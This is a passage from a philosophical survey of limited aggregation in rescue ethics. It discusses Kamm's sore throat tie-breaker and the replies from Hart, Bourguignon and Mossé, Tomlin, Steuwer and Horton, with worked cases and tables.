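Supporters of Kamm can reject van Gils's choice to compare weak claims with only the unmatched half of a stronger claim. A person whose claim is half matched still stands to lose all 20 years and, as van Gils acknowledges, could object to the rescuer's taking tiny claims into account. If the rescuer compares each weak claim with the whole of the stronger one, sore throats never become relevant just because little of the stronger claim remains unmatched.

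Van Gils and Tomlin also suggest an amendment for those who want to keep Kamm's verdict. After matching some claims, the rescuer would consider a further claim only if it is relevant to the weakest claim already matched. In the sore throat case, the only matched claims are to be saved from death, so C's claim fails the test and the rescuer flips a coin. Hart replies that claims to be saved from losing a hand also fail the test.

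Without C, the rescuer must give A an equal chance. If C's sore throat settles the choice, it permits the rescuer to withhold that chance. Tadros suggests that supporters of local relevance could repair their view by denying that anything so minor can do this. Hart thinks this repair also fails, because it gets one of the cases wrong whether or not lost hands can give the rescuer such a permission. If they can, they are relevant to a death, and a hundred of them would outweigh one life. If they cannot, they do not break the tie between two lives.

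The objection assumes that any claim strong enough to deprive A of a chance of rescue is also strong enough to compete with A's claim to be rescued. Hart concedes in a footnote that Tadros could handle all three cases by giving up this assumption, as Hart later does.

### Two thresholds

On Hart's view, a claim must be stronger to outweigh a death than to break a tie between deaths. He calls the higher standard competing relevance. It is local, since a claim meets it if it is close enough in strength to a particular opposing claim to match or outweigh it. The lower standard, anchoring relevance, is global. A claim meets it if it is strong enough, compared with the strongest claim it competes with, to decide the choice once all stronger claims have matched one another. That strongest claim still sets the standard after another claim has matched it, because a tie-breaker settles which of the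 people with the strongest claims the rescuer will help.

To show how this works, Hart ranks claims by level, with death at level 1, paraplegia at 2, a lost limb at 3, a lost hand at 4 and a sore throat at 100. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above. He sets competing relevance at two levels and anchoring relevance at four, so a lost limb can compete with a death, while a lost hand can only break a tie between deaths. The rescuer then proceeds as follows:

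1. Find the strongest claim that remains. If it is too weak to break a tie, flip a coin.
2. If it is strong enough, check whether the other group has any claims that can compete with it. If not, save the group that has the strongest claim.
3. If there are such claims, match claims at the same level and set them aside, then match claims one level apart, then two. Return to the first step after each round.
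4. If no claims remain on either side, flip a coin.

In the sore throat case, the two deaths match in the first round. C's sore throat is then the strongest remaining claim, but it is 99 levels below death and anchoring relevance extends only four levels, so the rescuer flips a coin.

In the case of two lives and a hundred lost hands, the number of deaths is again equal on both sides. Losing a hand is three levels below death, which is close enough to break a tie. The first group has no remaining harms to weigh against the lost hands, so the rescuer saves the second group.

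When the choice is between saving one life and saving a hundred hands, the death is the strongest claim, and the rescuer looks for claims in the other group that can compete with it. A lost hand is one level too weak to compete, so the rescuer saves the life. If the hands could compete, they would outweigh the death, because each weighs an eighth as much as a death, so a hundred weigh as much as twelve and a half deaths.

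Claims below the lower threshold are too weak to break a tie, but they can still stop stronger claims from breaking it. Hart adds ten claims at level 5 to one of two tied lives and thirty claims at level 6 to the other. Only the level 5 claims are strong enough to break the tie. But twenty of the level 6 claims balance them, and the remaining ten are too weak to decide the outcome, so the rescuer flips a coin.

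The view fits all three verdicts, which is unsurprising given its two adjustable thresholds. It also needs a reason why it should take less to break a tie than to outweigh a death. Hart offers two. One is that an act can be disrespectful in itself, like saving hands instead of a life, or because of how the rescuer decided on it. Saving either of two dying people is not disrespectful, but choosing one for having blue eyes would be, and Hart thinks that a sore throat is a similarly disrespectful basis for the choice. But curing a sore throat is a reason to act, and blue eyes are not. The comparison also doesn't explain why the hands are a respectful basis and the sore throat is not.

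His other reason is more helpful. A begins with a claim to be saved, which is strong enough to exclude both sore throats and lost hands from consideration. But B has an equal claim, so A is left with a claim to an equal chance of being saved. Because this claim is weaker, it still excludes sore throats but no longer excludes lost hands.

### What a half chance of living can exclude

Bourguignon and Mossé make this idea more precise by proposing that a claim can break a tie between two deaths if and only if it is the kind of claim that could balance a fair 50% chance of living. A coin toss would give A that chance, and A loses it if another claim breaks the tie. Full-body paralysis can balance a death in large enough numbers, so it can also balance a 50% chance of avoiding one. Paralysis in one leg cannot balance a death but can balance the 50% chance, which is why Kamm lets it break a tie.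 No number of sore throats can balance even that chance.

This may look circular, since A has a claim to a coin toss only if C's sore throat does not break the tie. Bourguignon and Mossé reply that they are comparing the choice with C to the choice without C. A can complain that fairness would have required a coin toss without C, and that a sore throat is not weighty enough to change this. To judge whether A is right, we only have to compare a sore throat with a 50% chance of living, which we can do without first deciding what breaks a tie.

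Other philosophers explain Kamm's verdict by saying that it would disrespect A to let a sore throat decide. Bourguignon and Mossé agree that the choice would be disrespectful, but they think that saying so adds little to calling it wrong, because wrongful acts in general are disrespectful in that they fail to show due regard for somebody's claims. On the fair-chance account, the choice disrespects A because A loses a 50% chance of living for the sake of something that could not justify the loss.

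It also fits another of Kamm's cases, which Hart (2023) recalls in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*. The rescuer can choose at random by flipping either an ordinary coin or a magic coin that also cures C's sore throat. It seems clear that the rescuer should flip the magic coin. C's sore throat does count for something when curing it doesn't disadvantage A.

Bourguignon and Mossé aim to explain Kamm's verdict, not to argue for it. Someone who would let the sore throat decide can accept their explanation. They can either give no weight to claims to a fair chance or hold that enough sore throats could balance a half chance of living. Norcross would presumably take the second view, since he thinks enough headaches can outweigh a whole life. The account therefore gives him no new reason to flip the coin, but it shows where he and Kamm disagree.

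### One lost finger or a hundred

Bourguignon and Mossé ask what kind of claim could balance a half chance of living, and Hart's thresholds likewise measure only how strong each claim is. In his thesis, Hart came to think that the number of tie-breaking claims should matter too. Suppose that some people will each lose a finger unless the rescuer saves a particular one of two dying people. Hart thinks a single finger should not decide who lives, but that enough fingers should. His earlier view rules this out, because it lets a hundred lost fingers break the tie only if one lost finger could. It also implies, oddly, that if a lost hand is the weakest claim that can break the tie alone, then no number of people who will each lose four fingers can break it together.

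John Broome believes in full aggregation, but his theory of fairness also gives weight to each person's claim to a fair chance. One sore throat does not outweigh A's claim to a coin toss, so he agrees with Kamm about the original case. Enough lost fingers would outweigh it, as Hart wants, but so would enough sore throats, which is a problem for the theory.

Tadros would welcome that result. In an example that Hart quotes, saving B leaves a little medicine, which the rescuer can use to find a cure for the common cold and spare billions of people a sore throat. Tadros thinks the rescuer should save B. Hart agrees, but suggests that curing the common cold is an achievement in its own right, and that humanity as a whole may have a claim to it. If the rescuer would only be treating billions of sore throats, Hart would still flip a coin. But the people with sore throats get the same relief either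 way, so anyone who agrees with Tadros about the cure has some reason to suspect that sore throats do add up.

A different example causes more trouble for Broome. Two groups contain equal numbers of people with sore throats, and the second also contains someone who is dying. The rescuer should obviously save the second group. But everyone in the first group has a small claim to a fair chance, and for Broome these claims add up. Suppose a life matters a thousand times as much as a sore throat, so that a fair lottery would give the first group one chance in a thousand. Holding the lottery exposes the dying person to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, however many people there are. Not holding it becomes more unfair with every added sore throat, so with enough of them the rescuer must hold the lottery. When Hart raised this in 2022, Broome accepted the conclusion and replied that we should not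 trust intuitions about what would be true "however many there are".

Hart's revised view, Aggregate Relevant Tiebreakers, combines relevance with weighing. A tie-breaking claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim to a fair chance, and a claim to a fair chance counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest opposing tie-breaker. The rescuer then adds up the claims that count on each side. On this view, sore throats never break a tie between deaths, but enough lost fingers do. The dying person among people with sore throats is sure of rescue.

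The revised view also supports Kamm's verdict on much larger groups. If 1,000 people are dying on one island and 1,001 on another, Kamm thinks it may be right to give the islands equal chances and infers that the extra life has become irrelevant. Hart finds it wrong to call anyone's death irrelevant. He imagines two islands with 1,000 people each, and pirates who maroon one more person on one of them. He thinks the newcomer's claim counts in full, but that a thousand people's claims to a fair chance outweigh it.

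Hart thinks the extra person should settle a choice between saving one life and saving two, but not a choice between 1,000 and 1,001, even though the second choice only adds 999 dying people to each side of the first. Anyone who finds this unacceptable could reject Kamm's verdict on the islands and still agree with Hart about the lost fingers.

### When N people share the chance

Each person in the sore throat case has a half chance because there are two people to choose between. Bourguignon and Mossé extend their account to N people, of whom the rescuer can save only one. Each has a fair chance of 1/N, and a claim can break the tie if and only if it is the kind that could balance that chance. If Alice, Bob and Carla are dying and saving Alice would also help Terry, Terry's claim breaks the tie only if it could balance a one-in-three chance of living.

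They then make N larger than the number of people who have ever bought a lottery ticket. Each person's fair chance is now tiny, and whether a sore throat may break the tie depends on how much that chance is worth.

A claim to a chance may get weaker as the chance gets smaller. If N is large enough, a sore throat can then balance someone's fair chance of living, and so break the tie. Kamm anticipated this in a footnote in 2005. Bourguignon and Mossé find it perhaps plausible, since people with almost no hope of rescue might be expected to make their peace with death, and might be unfair to complain about losing so slight a chance. The idea fits well with ex ante views, which judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, but these views do not strictly require it. A fair chance may be worth more to someone than the survival it can be expected to bring, so its value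 need not shrink as fast as the chance does.

The other possibility is that a claim to a fair chance of living keeps significant weight however small the chance is. A sore throat then never breaks the tie. This fits better with ex post views, on which we judge a risk by what actually happens to people. If the rescuer had drawn lots, somebody would have won, and that person can object to losing their life, not just a tiny chance of living. Surprisingly, on this reading it is worse to let a sore throat decide among very many people than between two. In Kamm's original case only A loses a fair chance, but here everyone does except the person whose rescue also cures the sore throat.

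The total loss grows with the number of people, N, even if we measure it purely in chances of survival. When the rescuer picks one person outright, the other N − 1 people each lose a 1/N chance, for a total of (N − 1)/N. This is 0.5 for two people and 0.999 for a thousand. A sore throat therefore becomes a better tie-breaker as N grows only if the rescuer compares it with each person's lost chance separately, as in Bourguignon and Mossé's formula, rather than with the total.

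## When each group contains people with different harms

In the sore throat case, whoever saves B from death also cures C's sore throat, so B and C form a mixed group, one whose members face harms of different sizes. Philosophers usually test limited aggregation on simpler choices, such as one death against many headaches, in which everyone in a group faces the same harm. Tomlin argues that supporters of limited aggregation cannot confine it to those choices, because they could then no longer appeal to Kamm's tie-breaking cases for support. The view would also rarely apply to real patients, who suffer the same condition to very different degrees.

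Difficulties arise once a choice involves three sizes of harm, even if each group faces only one of them.

### A dying person as a third option

With Tomlin's numbers, a rescuer who can help either 10 people facing severe impairment or 100 facing mild impairment should help the 100. If a third option is to save one dying person, helping the 100 would mean letting someone die to prevent mild impairments, which limited aggregation forbids. The 10 severe impairments still outweigh the death, so the rescuer should help the 10. Adding the third option therefore changes the choice from the 100 to the 10, even though the rescuer doesn't save the dying person.

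Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead have each made a version of this objection. It appeals to the principle of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that adding a new option should not make us switch from one old option to another. A diner who prefers soup to salad has no reason to switch to salad after learning that fish is also available.

Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the dying person changes what helping the 100 would involve. Helping the 100 would now show disrespect to someone whose life is at stake, while helping the ten would not. Tomlin finds this convincing. Privitera (2017) disagrees, arguing in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems caused by cyclic choices.

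Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, accepts that Voorhoeve's theory is consistent but doubts that respect demands so much. Her rescuer has three options:

- Save one person from death.
- Save 1,000 people from serious injury.
- Save 999 people from serious injury and cure a million headaches.

Mann assumes that 100 serious injuries outweigh a death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh a serious injury. In a two-way choice, preventing 999 injuries and a million headaches would then be better than either preventing 1,000 injuries or preventing the death, and the 999 injuries alone would outweigh the death. But when all three options are available, Voorhoeve's theory holds that the death makes the headaches irrelevant to the whole choice, so the rescuer should prevent the 1,000 injuries. Mann thinks respect may only require that headaches not count against the death. Since the injuries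 alone outweigh the death, it doesn't seem disrespectful to the dying person to let a million headaches outweigh one more injury.

Tomlin makes a related point about a hospital with a budget of $1 million. It can save a dying patient for very little and spend the rest on either extremely expensive treatment for patients facing severe impairment or cheap treatment for a great many patients facing mild impairment. If the dying patient's claim makes every mild claim irrelevant, the hospital must treat the patients facing severe impairment, even though treating those facing mild impairment would do more good and the dying patient survives either way.

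### Tomlin's anchoring problem

Voorhoeve's theory counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Tomlin points out that this is ambiguous when groups are mixed. Suppose one group contains people facing death and people facing mild impairment, and the other contains people facing severe impairment. The mild claims are too weak to be relevant to the deaths, but they compete only with the severe claims, to which they are relevant. It is unclear whether the rescuer should measure each claim against the strongest claim in the whole choice or only against the strongest on the opposing side. Tomlin calls this the anchoring problem and argues that both answers lead to absurd results.

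Suppose the rescuer decides whether a claim counts by comparing it only with the claims on the opposing side. One dying person competes with ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The billion claims don't count, because they compete with a death. The newcomer's claim does count, because it competes only with impairments, and it may tip the balance. If it does, the rescuer must save one person from death and one from mild impairment, and leave ten people with severe impairment and a billion with mild impairment.

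This breaks the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding whom to save, which Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims. Appealing to respect doesn't help, because it was not disrespectful to save the ten instead of the dying person, and it is hard to see why it would be disrespectful to save the same ten and a billion others.

Measuring every claim against the strongest in the whole choice treats equal claims equally, but it can make a group less worth saving when one of its members turns out to have a stronger claim. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, and their ethics adviser sends them to the 100. On the way, they learn that one of the 100 is dying. The adviser now tells them to turn around, because the dying person's claim makes the mild claims irrelevant and is outweighed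 on its own by the ten severe impairments. This breaks Tomlin's Principle of Addition, which says that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth choosing over a fixed alternative. The crew can hardly justify turning back as respect for the dying person, since they are leaving that person behind.

Tomlin also tries a rule under which all mild claims count as soon as one does. Suppose a rescuer can save either one dying person or a large crowd facing mild impairment, and should save the dying person. One more person facing mild impairment then joins the dying person. The newcomer's claim is relevant to the equal claims in the crowd, so it counts, and so do all the crowd's claims. If the crowd is large enough, the rescuer should now save the crowd, even though the only change was an extra person on the dying person's side.

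Tomlin fears that no rule of this kind can satisfy both principles. A rule that holds different claims to different standards may treat equal claims unequally, while under a single standard, a new claim can raise that standard and so weaken the case for helping its own group. Mann has defended the rule that compares claims only with those on the opposing side, but these cases led Tomlin to give up any fixed division of claims into relevant and irrelevant.

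### Steuwer's veto

Under local relevance, the rescuer compares claims one by one. This avoids both of Tomlin's results but allows a choice between two lives to be made on the basis of a sore throat. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, tries to combine the advantages of local relevance with Kamm's verdict. His rescuer starts with the strongest claim and works down, balancing each claim against relevant claims on the other side. A balanced claim can no longer settle the choice alone, but its holder can still exclude claims too weak to be relevant to it, if counting them would mean that the holder is not rescued.

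Steuwer bases both parts of the theory on what a rescuer could say to the people left behind. A rescuer can respectfully tell a dying person that others needed saving from paraplegia, but saying that others had headaches would trivialise the person's death.

In his examples, ten moderate impairments balance one severe impairment, and ten mild impairments balance one moderate impairment. Mild impairments are relevant to moderate ones but not to severe ones.

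| Case | First group | Second group | Steuwer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 severe, 1 moderate | 10 moderate, 11 mild | Save the first group |
| Two | 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate | Save the first group |
| Three | 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate, 2 mild | Save the second group |

In Case One, the ten moderate impairments in the second group balance the severe one in the first. That leaves one moderate impairment in the first group against eleven mild ones in the second, which together would outweigh it. But then the person facing severe impairment would lose because of mild impairments, so she vetoes counting them. Her group then wins by one moderate impairment.

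In Case Two, ten of the moderate impairments balance the severe one, and ten of the mild ones balance the remaining moderate one. The one mild impairment left over tips the balance toward the first group. The person facing severe impairment has no reason to veto the mild claims, because they help her. The people facing moderate impairment cannot veto them, because mild impairments are relevant to moderate ones.

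Case Three adds two mild impairments to the second group. One balances the mild impairment that decided Case Two, and the other decides the case in favor of the second group. According to Steuwer, the person facing severe impairment cannot object, because the eleven moderate impairments would outweigh her claim even if the rescuer ignored every mild one.

Steuwer admits an asymmetry, since weak claims count when they favour the person with the strongest claim but not when they would defeat her. He argues that the person facing severe impairment would have grounds to complain of disrespect if the mild impairments were counted in Case One, but nobody would if they were counted in Case Two.

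This defence is harder to sustain in Case Three, which differs from Case Two only by two mild impairments. Because of them, someone facing severe impairment is no longer rescued, although no number of mild impairments is supposed to outweigh a severe one. Steuwer can reply that this person needed the mild impairments on her side to be rescued in Case Two, so she cannot ask the rescuer to ignore those on the other side. That seems fair to her, but a very small claim can still decide what happens to someone with much more at stake.

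The theory handles Tomlin's cases well. The lifeboat stays on course because the dying person has no reason to veto the 100 claims on the same side. One mild impairment cannot defeat a billion, since a veto excludes mild impairments from both sides. In the sore throat case, A vetoes C's claim, so the two deaths tie. Steuwer leaves open whether the rescuer must then give A and B equal chances or may save either one.

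More strangely, the veto allows equal additions to both groups to reverse the verdict. If one more person facing severe impairment joins each group in Case Two, the newcomer in the second group can veto the mild impairments. With those excluded, the second group wins because it has one more moderate impairment than the first. Steuwer accepts this reversal because the second group now contains someone whom it would be disrespectful to abandon for the sake of mild impairments.

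### Ten severe illnesses on each side

Bourguignon and Mossé examine another case in which equal additions may reverse a verdict. They suppose that one death balances ten severe illnesses and that those ten balance 1,000 mild ones, so one severe illness balances 100 mild ones. For Tomlin, by contrast, ten mild impairments are enough to outweigh a severe one.

| Stage | First group | Second group |
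|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 1,001 mild illnesses |
| 2 | 1 death, 10 severe illnesses | 10 severe illnesses, 1,001 mild illnesses |

At stage 1, the rescuer should save the dying person. Van Gils, Tomlin and Korbinian Rüger think the rescuer should switch to the second group at stage 2. That group's ten severe illnesses balance the death, so the first group's ten severe illnesses are weighed against the 1,001 mild ones, which are relevant to them and outweigh them by one. On this approach, the severe illnesses "activate" mild ones that did not count at stage 1.

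Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation of the sore throat verdict rules out the switch. Without the last mild illness, the groups would tie by the same reasoning, and a fair choice between them would give the dying person a half chance of living. They stipulate that no number of mild illnesses, such as sore throats, can balance that half chance. The last one therefore does not break the tie, and adding thousands more would not justify the switch either.

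Van Gils, Tomlin and Rüger can reject this argument because they already allow a sore throat to break a tie between two deaths. It counts against anyone who accepts Kamm's verdict and this explanation of it but wants to switch groups. Even for them, it doesn't restore the verdict at stage 1. If the other claims tie, the rescuer must flip a coin at stage 2, and the dying person's chance of rescue drops from certainty to one half because ten equally ill people joined each side. Steuwer's veto would keep the rescue certain.

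### Horton's argument for always aggregating

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton uses equal additions to argue against every form of limited aggregation. In his example, which van Gils sets out in detail, 20 lost arms outweigh a death and 4,000 lost fingers outweigh 20 lost arms. A lost finger is relevant to a lost arm but not to a death, so the rescuer should save one life rather than 4,000 fingers. Horton then adds to each side 20 people who will each lose an arm.

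The rescuer could match the 20 arms in one group with the 20 in the other, and the death with the 4,000 fingers. The rescuer would then save the dying person's group. But the rescuer could also match the death with the other group's 20 arms, and the 20 arms in the dying person's group with the 4,000 fingers. The rescuer would then save the other group. Matching arms with arms seems a natural way to avoid this reversal.

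Horton answers by building the same groups from two separate choices. The first is between saving one person's life and saving 20 arms, and the second is between saving 20 arms and saving 4,000 fingers. We should save the arms in the first choice and the fingers in the second. Combining the options we rejected gives one group, and combining the options we chose gives the other. But if we match arms with arms, only the life and the fingers are left to compare, so we should save the group we rejected. Supporters of limited aggregation must therefore accept that the verdict reverses either when we add equal claims to both sides or when we combine separate choices. Full aggregation avoids both reversals, and Horton concludes that we should always aggregate.

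He also strengthens the example by adding a million lost arms to the dying person's side. He adds only 20 lost arms to the other side, which now contains an enormous number of lost fingers. On van Gils's version of local relevance, the rescuer still switches away from the dying person. Van Gils is tempted to accept this.

In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) describes a rescuer who must choose between saving one dying person and saving 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join the dying person, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other group. If the rescuer matches the death with the lost limbs and the paraplegias with the lost fingers, the dying person's group loses, although it gained more people, with worse injuries, than the other group did. Hart thinks nobody should accept this result.

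Hart says that Steuwer's view has a version of the same fault, which appears when Steuwer's Case Two is changed slightly. Each group gains one person facing severe impairment, and the first group also gains five people facing mild impairment. The added person facing severe impairment in the second group vetoes all the mild impairments, so the first group loses even though more people were added to it than to the second.

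Hart's rule of matching the closest claims first prevents such reversals. The lost limbs are then matched with some of the paraplegias, which leaves the death to be weighed against lost fingers, so the rescuer saves the dying person's group. He argues that this also gives the people who are not saved a better explanation, because their claims are compared with claims more like their own.

The rescuer must still accept that merging choices can reverse a verdict, but Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation has this result. On his exchange rates, the same four sets of people give these verdicts:

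| Separate choice | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | 5 lost limbs |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | 1 death |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 lost limbs | 100 paraplegias |

The top two rows favour the people with lost limbs and fingers, and the bottom two favour the dying person and the people facing paraplegia. If the rescuer can save only one of these combined groups, two sets of people who are favoured in their own rows will go unsaved. Steuwer makes the same point with different numbers.

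Hart thinks this is less troubling than it looks, because things often have a different value when combined. A football team with the better player in every position can lose to one that plays well together. Claims interact too, since a death can make a lost finger irrelevant. He still denies that a group should lose because it gained claims that were better in some respect and worse in none. When the separate choices merge, neither side's new claims are better in this way, because one side gains more people and the other gains people with worse injuries.

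Horton uses two pairs of buttons to try to show how odd the merging result is. In Hart's terms, the left pair saves either the dying person or the five limbs, and the right pair saves either the people facing paraplegia or the 1,000 fingers. You may press one button in each pair. Horton suggests that pressing both at once would make this a single choice, so the dying person's life could depend on whether your arms are long enough to reach both. Hart replies that the length of your arms is irrelevant. Pressing a button on the left doesn't limit what you can do on the right, so you have two separate choices either way. They would become one choice if the buttons were wired so that saving the limbs prevented you from helping the people facing paraplegia, and saving the fingers prevented you from saving the dying person.

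This answers the point about arms, but now whether the dying person is saved depends on the wiring. With separate wires, you can save any of four combinations, and on Hart's view you should save the limbs and the fingers. Shared wires remove two combinations that you would not have chosen, yet on Hart's view you should now save the dying person and the people facing paraplegia. Removing unwanted options has reversed the choice, much as adding one did in Tomlin's three-group case. Hart can give a similar reply, that with shared wires you would be saving fingers instead of a life. Horton can answer that the five limbs were already enough to outweigh that life.
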